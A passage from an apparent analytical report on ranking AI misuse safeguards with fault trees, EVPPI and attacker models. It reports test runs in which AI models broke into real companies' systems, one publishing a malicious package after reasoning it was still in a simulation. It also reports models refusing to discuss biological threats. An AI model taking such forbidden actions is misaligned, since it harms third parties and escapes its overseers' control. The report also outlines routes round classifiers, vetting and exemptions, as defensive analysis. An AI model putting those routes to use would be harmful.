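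To find out whether anyone had exploited it, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other use. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

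This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts. Although 30 of those showed no clear misuse, nearly one in ten of the whole set could still involve misuse. Red-teaming is also the job that Anthropic thinks an attacker could have got. Anthropic still considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

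Its greater concern is that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak. The contractor cases show that this is possible, but not how common it is.

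### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using them. Anthropic said it couldn't apply the order selectively, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to a summary by the software company Appwrite. Vercel told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know whether access would return. Anthropic later restored access.

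The government hasn't published the full technical basis for its order, but Anthropic understood that the reason was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?*, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model.

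That is a reasonable defence if the technique works only on easy problems, but a demonstration on easy problems doesn't show how well it would work on hard ones. Even a narrow jailbreak can matter for a cyberattack, which may need only a few answers. An analyst with only Anthropic's description could list "the user evades the classifier" as a failure that may have happened, but couldn't say how serious it was.

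The suspension is better evidence about the last resort in a misuse safety case, which is to restrict access when the other safeguards stop working. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer promises to do this within a month if necessary. Anthropic showed that it can withdraw a model quickly. But it acted under a legal order that it disagreed with, so the suspension doesn't show whether it would do the same voluntarily, at the same cost to its business. Anthropic also could not restrict access for only the users named in the order.

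### Break-ins during safety tests

The next case involved no malicious user. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability on simulated networks, some supplied by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

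Anthropic runs these tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring because it wants to measure what the model itself can do. Isolation from the internet was supposed to make that safe. Without it, the only remaining layer was the models' safety training, and the three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data in live use.
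- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. It had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, before PyPI's own security removed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

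Anthropic calls these three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That seems right about how they began, but the models' training was also a safeguard, and it stopped only one of the three models, after a break-in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

The earliest break-in happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found it in July. It began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic lists several checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time, and either company could have done more of them.

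In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) asks whether anyone collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. He also disputes Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have blocked the attacks, because nobody outside the company can check this without the logs. News coverage doesn't settle the matter, because Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) both rely on Anthropic's statement for the cause.

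In OpenAI's case, the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw instead of an open connection. According to Casar, OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but that its significance was not escalated. This administrative failure resembles the unanswered alert in the worked example.

These were containment failures, so they provide no evidence of how often vetting or classifiers stop a malicious customer. The lesson about configuration still applies to misuse defences. A developer may have a good reason to switch off several layers, such as running a test or serving a trusted laboratory, but whatever replaces them can then become a single point of failure.

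Anthropic has since addressed some of this. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has also extended offline monitoring to most internal use of its most capable agents, and is building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

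### Was the contractor a common cause?

Meta disclosed its own test incident on 5 August 2026, and Google confirmed one in September. Both companies had also used the contractor Irregular, which makes it an obvious suspect.

The three incidents in Anthropic's case clearly had a common cause. One misunderstanding about internet access affected three exercises and three models, so a fault tree should treat that misunderstanding as one event. An analyst who treated the incidents as independent failures would overestimate how often such misunderstandings arise and underestimate how much damage each one can do.

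A contractor shared by three companies is weaker evidence of a common cause, like a shared label in Vesely and colleagues' search. An investigator would have to show that the same thing went wrong each time, such as a default setting that Irregular used for all its clients. One correction at Irregular could then protect them all. If each client had misunderstood something different, that correction might help only one of them, and each company would also need to improve its own checks.

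The order of events could also make the contractor look worse than it was. After Anthropic named Irregular, the contractor's other clients had good reason to check its tests first. They might have found just as many problems with other contractors if they had looked as hard. Finding out would require comparing Irregular's tests with other contractors' tests, including those in which nothing went wrong.

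### What incident records leave out

An incident can prove that a route to failure exists, which is enough to justify adding it to a fault tree. Estimating the route's probability also requires knowing how many attempts were made, which developers rarely publish, and how many failures went unnoticed, which they seldom know.

Anthropic's test incidents come closest to having a rate, with six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and it isn't clear how many had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be about one in 167. In September, Casar was still asking which period, models and types of test the total covered.

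There isn't even a doubtful total for misuse by customers. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes a selection of the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Almost none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The stricter safeguards on those models may deter attackers, but it's also possible that fewer attackers tried them, or that the successful ones went undetected. The report can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

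Companies also choose what to disclose. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so counting public incidents would penalise the company that reports the most. Even Anthropic's Risk Report is incomplete. When Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft, the model objected that the company had redacted an entire incident when it could have given a general description.

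The most serious distortion comes from failures that also remove the evidence that they happened. The internal-use flag switched off the logs along with the classifiers, and a wrongly granted exemption in the worked example suppresses alerts. If the developer in that example investigated only campaigns that raised an alert, it would discover 13% of the successful ones and find in every case that somebody had ignored the alert. It would never see a wrongly granted exemption, although these account for 54% of the risk.

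## Ranking safeguards with uncertain probabilities

Incident records rarely give a failure rate for any single safeguard, so most of the probabilities in a developer's fault tree will be estimates. Sometimes one of these estimates determines the whole ranking. In the worked example, suppose the company changes nothing, but a second analyst thinks the figure for wrongly granted exemptions (X) is ten times too high, and a third thinks it is ten times too low.

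| Estimate of X | Top event | Share removed: X | Share removed: V (vetting) | Share removed: F (classifier evaded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0047 | 11% | 89% | 59% |
| 0.005 | 0.0092 | 54% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 0.0540 | 92% | 7% | 5% |

X ranks first of the six events in the original analysis and last in the second analyst's. An error this large is quite possible. With the nuclear industry's base rates for human error, the estimate for X rose from 0.0011 to 0.0051 only because the reviewers had vaguer criteria and a longer queue.

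The Birnbaum ranking is the same in all three rows, but the developer can't use the Birnbaum measure to work out how much of today's risk comes from exemptions.

### Sampling the inputs

The usual remedy is to calculate the ranking many times with different inputs:

1. Give each basic event a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and decide which parts of the range are more likely.
2. Draw one value at random from each range and calculate the fault tree with that set of values.
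3. Note which event ranks first.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report how often each event ranked first.

This is a Monte Carlo simulation. Analysts in other industries commonly use it to carry uncertainty through fault trees, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review from SaferAI.

For the worked example, suppose the estimate for X could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, those for F and G by a factor of three, and those for M and R by a factor of two. Each of these ranges is sampled uniformly on a log scale. V could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. All these ranges are invented. X then ranks first in about 52% of runs and V in the other 48%. The remaining four events never rank first, because every route they belong to also needs V. Nearly all the instability comes from X, since X still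 ranks first in only 54% of runs when the other five events are fixed at their original values.

Counting first places makes X and V look tied because it ignores the size of the lead. X averages 0.0107 across its range, about twice its middle value of 0.005, because the range extends much further above that value than below it. With the other five events fixed, perfect exemption decisions would remove 72% of the average risk and perfect vetting 28%. When X ranks first, it often leads by a wide margin, while V tends to rank first when the total risk is low. A developer should therefore report the average reduction in risk as well as the number of first places.

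Drawing each value separately can also be a mistake. If one overworked team grants exemptions, changes settings and answers alerts, then X, G and R are probably all high or all low. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's companion report on cyberattacks, preserves such links by using a single expert's estimates in each run, so a pessimist's high numbers stay together.

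Showing each expert's results separately can also help. If one expert puts X at 0.0005 and another at 0.05, a single averaged curve hides their disagreement about which safeguard to fix. Touzet and colleagues describe a scale of increasingly thorough ways to treat uncertainty. The top level is a family of risk curves whose spread shows how far the sources differ.

Sampling can't correct a tree that leaves something out. The developer's original tree had three events and no exemptions, so simulating it a million times would produce a neat distribution in which X never ranked first.

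### Which number is worth measuring

If a ranking depends on X, the developer could try to measure X before spending money on a safeguard. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the answer would change what the developer does. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) puts a number on this. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, defines it as the expected drop in harm from learning one input before choosing an intervention:

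EVPPI = (lowest average risk if the developer must choose now) − (average of the lowest risks if it learns the input first)

Take the choice between a classifier that users evade a tenth as often and an exemption process with a tenth as many mistakes. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose X is either 0.0005 or 0.0095, with equal chances, so that its average is still 0.005. The table gives the probability of the top event after each project:

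| Project | If X is 0.0005 | If X is 0.0095 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | 0.00218 | 0.01116 | 0.00667 |
| Stricter exemptions | 0.00422 | 0.00512 | 0.00467 |
| Better of the two in each case | 0.00218 | 0.00512 | 0.00365 |

A developer that has to choose now should choose stricter exemptions, which leave an average risk of 0.00467. If it could learn X first, it would switch to the classifier whenever X was low, and the average risk would fall to 0.00365. The difference, 0.00102, is the EVPPI of X, equivalent to about one fewer successful campaign in every thousand.

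EVPPI helps the developer decide what to investigate first, which can differ from what importance suggests fixing. For example, V (vetting) has the second-highest share of risk in the original analysis. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether V is 0.3 or 0.7. Stricter exemptions are the better project in both cases, so learning V wouldn't change the decision and its EVPPI is zero. An event that causes most of the risk also has zero EVPPI if the developer already knows its probability exactly.

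Perfect information is rarely available, so the EVPPI is an upper limit on what a study could be worth, but a small study can provide much of that value. Suppose, as before, that one malicious user in ten seeks an exemption. Reviewers then wrongly approve either 0.5% or 9.5% of these applications, depending on the value of X. If the developer submits 30 fake applications, it has an 86% chance of seeing no approvals in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. If it chose the classifier after seeing no approvals and stricter exemptions after seeing any, it would capture about 70% of the value of perfect information. Proving that the error rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 applications, but the developer doesn't need that proof for this decision.

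The result depends on the available projects. If a third project were better than both at every plausible value of X, measuring X would be worth nothing.

### An automated ranking of biological risks

Marx applied EVPPI to biological risk at a hackathon in April 2026 and used language models for most of the work an expert would normally do. First, Claude Code read a 2024 report on American biodefence and wrote chains of cause and effect, each running from a source of risk to a harm. Many chains contained the same event in different words, so a second language model proposed merging similar entries, and a separate call to the same model scored each proposal from 0 to 10. The program accepted merges that scored at least 8 and didn't create a loop.

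A language model then estimated a low, middle and high probability for each event, and a range of damage in dollars for each harm. Marx simulated the resulting network 1,000 times and ranked the events in three ways:

- **Betweenness centrality** is the share of shortest paths through the network that pass through an event. It depends only on how the events connect and uses no probabilities.
- **Birnbaum importance** works as before, except that it measures expected damage in dollars instead of the probability of a top event.
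- **EVPPI** is the value of learning the event's probability before choosing an intervention.

The rankings differ considerably. A decline in vaccine effectiveness ranks third by betweenness, first by Birnbaum importance and 13th by EVPPI. Contradictory policies between government agencies rank 42nd by Birnbaum importance but third by EVPPI. On these estimates, improving agency coordination is unlikely to reduce harm by much, but researching it would be useful.

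Acting on this would be unwise, and Marx recommends against it. He isn't an expert on biological risk and says he couldn't judge the quality of the chains. Nobody compared the probabilities with experts' estimates or past outbreaks. The language model scored its own estimates in a second pass, which is a weak check. Marx tested the merging step more directly, on pairs of phrases that should and shouldn't match. Claude Code wrote nearly all the program in a weekend, without a full human review. The language models sometimes refused to discuss biological threats, so the network may leave out the risks that matter most for misuse.

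Some of the events are failures of safeguards, such as contact tracing, but these safeguards belong to the public health system. The early version of the network includes one event about people removing an AI tool's safeguards, but the final version doesn't, apparently because the program merged it with something else. The project therefore shows that someone can produce all three rankings with few resources, but it doesn't show which of a developer's layers is weakest.

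### A risk model with expert estimates

SaferAI put much more work into the inputs for its cyber risk report. The report covers nine kinds of cyberattack and multiplies four factors to get the expected annual damage from each: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the previous one.

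The team represented each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every quantity has a probability distribution and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Each network starts with an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks, so an analyst can enter a new system's scores and get a new estimate of the damage.

Experts estimated the link between scores and damage for one of the nine attacks, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This attack needed 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight attacks the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different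 experts.

Where the language model and the human experts estimated the same scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Its estimates also varied less than the experts'. This is a particular problem for a ranking by value of information, which gives little or no weight to a number that is wrongly treated as known. Marx's EVPPI ranking could have the same weakness, since a language model chose all its ranges.

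### Shapley values

The SaferAI team wanted to know which factors caused the increase in damage when attackers have AI. Simple shares of the increase can't be used to determine this because they overlap.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a total among its causes so that the parts add up. The analyst introduces the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each change. In the original worked example, preventing event V removes 45% of the risk, preventing event F removes 30%, and preventing both removes 45%.

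| Order | Credit to V | Credit to F |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent V, then F | 45% | 0% |
| Prevent F, then V | 15% | 30% |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30% | 15% |

The two values add up to the 45% of risk that both changes remove together, but neither value shows how much risk one change would remove on its own. A developer that achieved perfect vetting and did nothing else would remove 45% of the risk, not 30%. Shapley values are useful for reporting where the risk comes from, but the share of risk removed is a better guide for choosing a single investment.

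SaferAI's version is simpler because its four factors multiply and the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where their order makes no difference. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled their chance of success, damage would rise sixfold. The number of attackers would account for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the increase on that scale, and their chance of success for the other 61%.

In the team's results, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The main cause varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. All four factors contributed to the uncertainty in the total to a similar extent, so measuring just one of them wouldn't reduce that uncertainty much, unlike in the worked example.

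Several factors had negative values, which would mean that AI hindered attackers. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges for attacks with AI were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI. Losing the long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so some of the apparent hindrance is probably an artefact of the ranges. The average of X in the worked example would also fall if an analyst cut off the top of its range.

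As it stands, the model can't rank misuse safeguards because it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so it leaves out the developer's classifiers and account checks. An analyst could add these as further steps that an attacker has to complete, but would then need to estimate how often each one fails and how often they fail together.

### Precise distributions or broad bands

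Touzet and colleagues want developers to combine scenarios, such as fault trees, with full probability distributions. They suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which parts of a tree to quantify first. They also recommend Bayesian networks and other methods that represent dependence between events.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use broad bands instead of exact probabilities, which they argue would give false precision for something that has never happened. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method the nuclear industry uses to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. Assessors break a scenario into steps, then place it in one of nine bands for likelihood and one of six for severity. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors must also record their evidence,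 their assumptions and how sensitive the result is to them.

With bands a factor of ten wide, X at 0.005 and all the other routes together at 0.0042 would both fall between one in 1,000 and one in 100, so they would tie. The tie fairly describes what the developer knows, but it doesn't help the developer choose a project.

Another rule is to use the highest well-justified estimate if assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning. This caution is sensible when deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release, but in a ranking it moves the most uncertain events to the top. If an assessor could justify 0.05 for X and the other estimates stayed the same, exemptions would make up 92% of the risk.

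Wisakanto and colleagues say that their estimates let organisations identify which parts of a pathway contribute most to risk. But their tool's summary gives the highest risk level for each group of AI abilities or areas of impact, not how much the risk would fall if one safeguard improved. To find that with their method, an assessor would have to change the safeguard's step and estimate the scenario again.

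None of these four works ranks a developer's misuse safeguards. SaferAI's model ranks factors and steps in an attack, Marx ranks events in a biodefence network, and the other two describe methods. All four could help someone build such a ranking, but they don't supply the missing failure rates.

### Explicit guesses and false precision

The main argument for using uncertain numbers is that people can challenge them. The SaferAI team says that published estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "low risk" does not. The three analysts at the start of this section can see that they disagree only about X. If each had written only that exemptions were or weren't a serious concern, they might have argued about the classifier instead.

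The opposing worry is that people trust a number because it looks exact. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn against this "quantitative bias". A manager who sees "54%" in a table may not read the paragraph that says the inputs are guesses. A warning from the people who made the numbers gives limited protection, since others can share the table without it.

The case for using a fault tree is strongest when its inputs can be checked. A developer can test its reviewers with fake applications and run the same attacks against two layers. But it can't wait for enough catastrophes to happen to check an estimate of their probability, and Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for rare, unprecedented events are very hard to validate. This is a good reason to use a fault tree to compare projects but to be much more sceptical of the total at the top.

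Some conclusions don't depend on the probabilities. X is a single point of failure whether its probability is 0.0005 or 0.05. The five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements. A developer could likewise require that no one person's mistake can switch off every layer, and could add a second approver before analysts agree on the probabilities.

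When the decision depends on an estimate, the developer can publish the value at which the decision would change. For example, if the other estimates are fixed and both projects take equal effort, making exemptions stricter is better than improving the classifier when X is above about 0.0028. An outsider who has seen how the developer handles applications could dispute that claim and would know what evidence to ask for.

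## Attackers who adapt, and the limits of fault trees

A developer could measure every probability in its fault tree perfectly and still find the ranking wrong a month later, because attackers respond to safeguards. By contrast, if the relay contacts in Vesely and colleagues' pressure tank jam three times in 100,000, they will keep jamming at about that rate whatever engineers change elsewhere in the plant.

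An attacker who fails can try again, using what they learned. They can also look for the route with the weakest safeguards. This behaviour can change which safeguard matters most, but equipment failure rates don't account for it.

### Failure per request, per account and per campaign

The probabilities in the worked example cover a user's whole campaign, but tests of safeguards usually measure single requests or applications. Suppose a test shows that the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests. (The numbers here are also invented.) An analyst would be wrong to enter 0.02 for F, the chance that the user evades the classifier. If each request has an independent 2% chance of evading it, a user who sends 200 requests has a 98% chance of getting at least one answer.

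0.98 would also be wrong, because one answer isn't sustained help. Suppose the user needs 30 answers, and each blocked request carries a 1% chance that the developer bans the account. An average account then lasts about 100 requests and yields two answers, so the user needs about 15 accounts, which takes about 30 applications if vetting admits half of them. The campaign's success depends mainly on whether the user will submit that many applications and whether the developer notices that they all come from one person, neither of which the classifier's miss rate measures.

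Vetting raises the same problem. If it admits half of all attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who applies five times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting in at least once.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. They may not be, because an application may succeed due to something that doesn't change between attempts, such as a convincing stolen passport. If half of malicious users have one and always get in, and the other half never do, the figure stays at 50% even after five attempts. If users' chances of success on each attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 83% get in within five attempts. A developer could find out which case is closest by having its testers reapply after a rejection.

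All these figures also rest on the assumption that the user's hundredth request is no more likely to succeed than the first. A real attacker remembers what worked, and after finding a universal jailbreak might need only one account. Learning has limits, though, and in Anthropic's public challenge very few of the people who got past the classifiers on the first question did so on all eight.

### An attacker who always evades the classifier

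Setting F to 1 crudely represents persistence by assuming that the user always evades the classifier eventually. This raises the probability of the top event from 0.00915 to 0.1443, or about one in seven.

A malicious user could also adapt by applying for an exemption. We can split the estimate of 0.005 for wrongly granted exemptions (X) into two guesses: one malicious user in ten applies, and reviewers approve 5% of those who do. If every malicious user applied and the approval rate stayed the same, X would be 0.05. The table compares the three attackers.

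| | Original attacker | Always evades the classifier | Always seeks an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.9% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Share removed: X (wrong exemption) | 54% | 3% | 92% |
| Share removed: V (vetting) | 45% | 97% | 7% |
| Share removed: M (monitoring misses activity) | 29% | 62% | 5% |
| Share removed: R (nobody acts on an alert) | 13% | 28% | 2% |

The developer's safeguards are the same in every column. Exemptions dominated the original analysis because the assumed attacker was poor at jailbreaks and seldom thought of asking for an exemption. Against the attacker who always evades the classifier, preventing all three administrative events (X, R and the accidental configuration change, G) would remove 31% of the risk, compared with 78% in the original analysis. Unanswered alerts become more important, but G stops mattering because this attacker gets past the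 classifier whether or not it is on.

The ranking of safeguards changes if more than about one malicious user in 160 can always evade the classifier and the rest are like the original attacker. Perfect vetting would then remove more risk than perfect exemption decisions.

Setting F to 1 gives a pessimistic limit rather than an estimate, because some attackers give up and the developer may patch a jailbreak before an attacker can use it. The calculation also leaves M at 0.2, although someone who spends weeks probing a classifier produces many blocked requests that monitoring could detect, so an analyst who changes F should also reconsider M.

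### Measuring effort

If a persistent attacker usually succeeds eventually, it may be more useful to measure how much work success takes. The uplift model in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does this by turning red-team hours into an estimate of harm. Measuring effort in hours also makes it easier to see how attackers switch between routes.

Suppose the user who needs 30 answers spends two hours on each account application. Using many accounts takes 30 applications, or 60 hours. Alternatively, the user could spend 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then open one account, which takes two applications on average, for a total of 54 hours.

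| Developer's change | Many accounts | Universal jailbreak | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 hours | 54 hours | 54 hours |
| Applications take twice as long | 120 hours | 58 hours | 58 hours |
| Jailbreak takes twice as long to find | 60 hours | 104 hours | 60 hours |
| Both | 120 hours | 108 hours | 108 hours |

Either change alone adds only four or six hours, because the user switches to the other route or was already on it. Together they add 54 hours. A developer that assessed the two projects separately would probably reject both.

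Effort also has a weakness as a measure, because the 50 hours apply only to the first person who finds the jailbreak. If that person publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

### Separating classes of attacker

The three columns in the earlier table are a simple version of another remedy, which is to calculate the tree separately for each class of attacker. This matters even when a developer has plenty of data on past attacks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, demonstrate the problem with hypothetical records of two kinds of terrorist attack:

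| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups, but A looks easier in the first row because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If the attackers then moved to B, the success rate within each group would roughly double.

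A developer's records could mislead it in the same way. Suppose most successful misuse came through ordinary accounts and hardly any through exemptions. Exemptions might be well protected, or skilled attackers might not have tried them yet.

If separate trees put the same project first for every class of attacker, the developer can go ahead with it without estimating how many attackers belong to each class. Otherwise, the developer still has to guess those numbers to choose a project.

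### The attacker's choice as a game

Security risk analysts argued at length about whether to assign probabilities to an intelligent enemy's choices. The argument began with a 2006 US Department of Homeland Security assessment that used event trees to compare 28 biological agents terrorists might release. Experts supplied the probability of each decision a terrorist would make.

A committee of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, reviewed the method and advised the department to correct several flaws before using it. One objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee recommended supplementing event trees with models in which attackers observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their goals. It gave three examples, one based on game theory.

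Brown and Cox give an example of what can go wrong without such a model. Everyone knows at the start that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The obvious prediction is that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

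That is correct if the attacker acts on the same information as the defender. But the attacker may be able to investigate first and discover whether a plan would work. The table gives the expected deaths that follow from the example's figures:

| What the attacker can find out first | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change the choice | 60,000 | 120,000 |
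| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's probabilities were accurate in all three rows, but they were misleading in the last two because the attacker acted on better probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation in this situation, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the light defence against both, since it never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths.

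They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because some attacks then never take place. By their numbers, however, this raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds.

People who misuse AI systems can test some routes much more easily than others. Anyone can try a jailbreak from a disposable account and see at once whether it works, but testing the exemption process means sending an application to a person who may remember it.

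In the worked example, suppose a malicious user has to pick one route. An ordinary malicious user has a 5% chance of success with an exemption and a 0.4% chance through the normal layers, so applying for an exemption is the better route. If the developer makes wrong approvals a tenth as common, this user's best chance falls from 5% to 0.5%. A second tenfold improvement lowers it only to 0.4%, because the user switches to the normal layers. An expert who always evades the classifier already has a 14% chance through the normal layers, so neither improvement to exemptions lowers the expert's best chance.

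An attacker can also choose to wait until conditions are good. Brown and Cox point out that the chance of success "given that an attack occurs" then depends on how long the attacker is prepared to wait. If the classifier is off on 1% of days at random, someone who checks every day will find it off after 100 days on average, so for that person G is close to certain.

#### The defence of fixed probabilities

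Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended the department's general approach. Ezell and colleagues argue that analysts can estimate probabilities from a baseline of current defences and current knowledge about attackers. When the defences change, the analysts should estimate again and show the new figures alongside the old ones.

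Ezell and colleagues also doubt that game models avoid the difficulty. A defender can rarely tell whether attackers have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans because of it, so a model that assumes attackers always respond in the best way may also be wrong. And intelligence analysts who avoid numbers can hide large disagreements. In a 1951 estimate, US analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility", and it later emerged that they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

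Reassessment is more practical for misuse safeguards than for terrorism. A developer can see thousands of blocked requests and rejected applications, so it has some chance of noticing when attackers change their methods. But it won't see the research they do on another company's model or on a stolen copy of its own. It therefore makes sense to use the baseline to choose the next project, after checking what an attacker would do once that project was finished. Brown and Cox are right that a ranking without this check can lead a developer to spend money defending a route that attackers are about to abandon.

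### Random and systematic failures

There are reasons to distrust failure rates besides attackers. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that hardware safety methods, including fault tree analysis, are unsuitable for AI.

Hardware parts fail at random, for example when radiation damages a circuit, and engineers can measure how often this happens. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a programming mistake produces the same failure every time the same conditions occur, until somebody changes the design. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because developers design the learning process but don't specify what the model learns, so they can't infer its behaviour from the design.

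Anthropic's internal-use flag was a failure of this kind. It kept the biology classifiers off continuously for contractors for eleven months and changed nothing for other customers. Saying that the classifier has a 1% chance of being off would describe neither group. A classifier's miss rate is misleading in the same way. If a prompt that gets through once will get through nearly every time, a 2% miss rate mostly reflects which prompts the testers chose, and an attacker will look for the prompts that get through.

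This objection is serious for the numbers in a fault tree, but less so for its structure. The wrongly granted exemption is a minimal cut set whether it happens at random or deliberately. The detailed part of Khlaaf's argument is also mainly about another method, failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from each component and lists the ways it can break. A fault tree starts from the harm, so it can include a design flaw or a human mistake as easily as a broken part.

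Khlaaf also recommends defining the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate and assessing its risks separately for each use. Doing the same would improve a fault tree for misuse. The tree should have separate "classifier is off" events for contractors, ordinary customers and exempt organisations.

### Harm without a failed component

Khlaaf thinks system-level methods are also necessary, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which aviation and car manufacturers already use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains how it would work for AI developers.

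The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control. A controller can be a person, a team or a program, and a control action is a command it gives. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some circumstances, and works out why each one might happen.

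To find the unsafe control actions, the analyst asks four questions about every command. Take the command to suspend an account, with invented examples:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The user divides the work among five accounts, and none of them reaches the alert threshold |
| Giving it causes a hazard | Each suspension shows the user which requests the monitoring recognises |
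| It comes at the wrong time | The analyst suspends the account after two days, but the user needed only one |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The suspension ends after 30 days, and the user comes back with the same method |

In the third example, every component works. The monitoring raises an alert on Monday morning. The developer's policy allows three days for a review, and on Wednesday an analyst reads the alert, judges it correctly and orders a suspension, which the software carries out at once. By then the user has had the answers for a day and is breaking into somebody's network.

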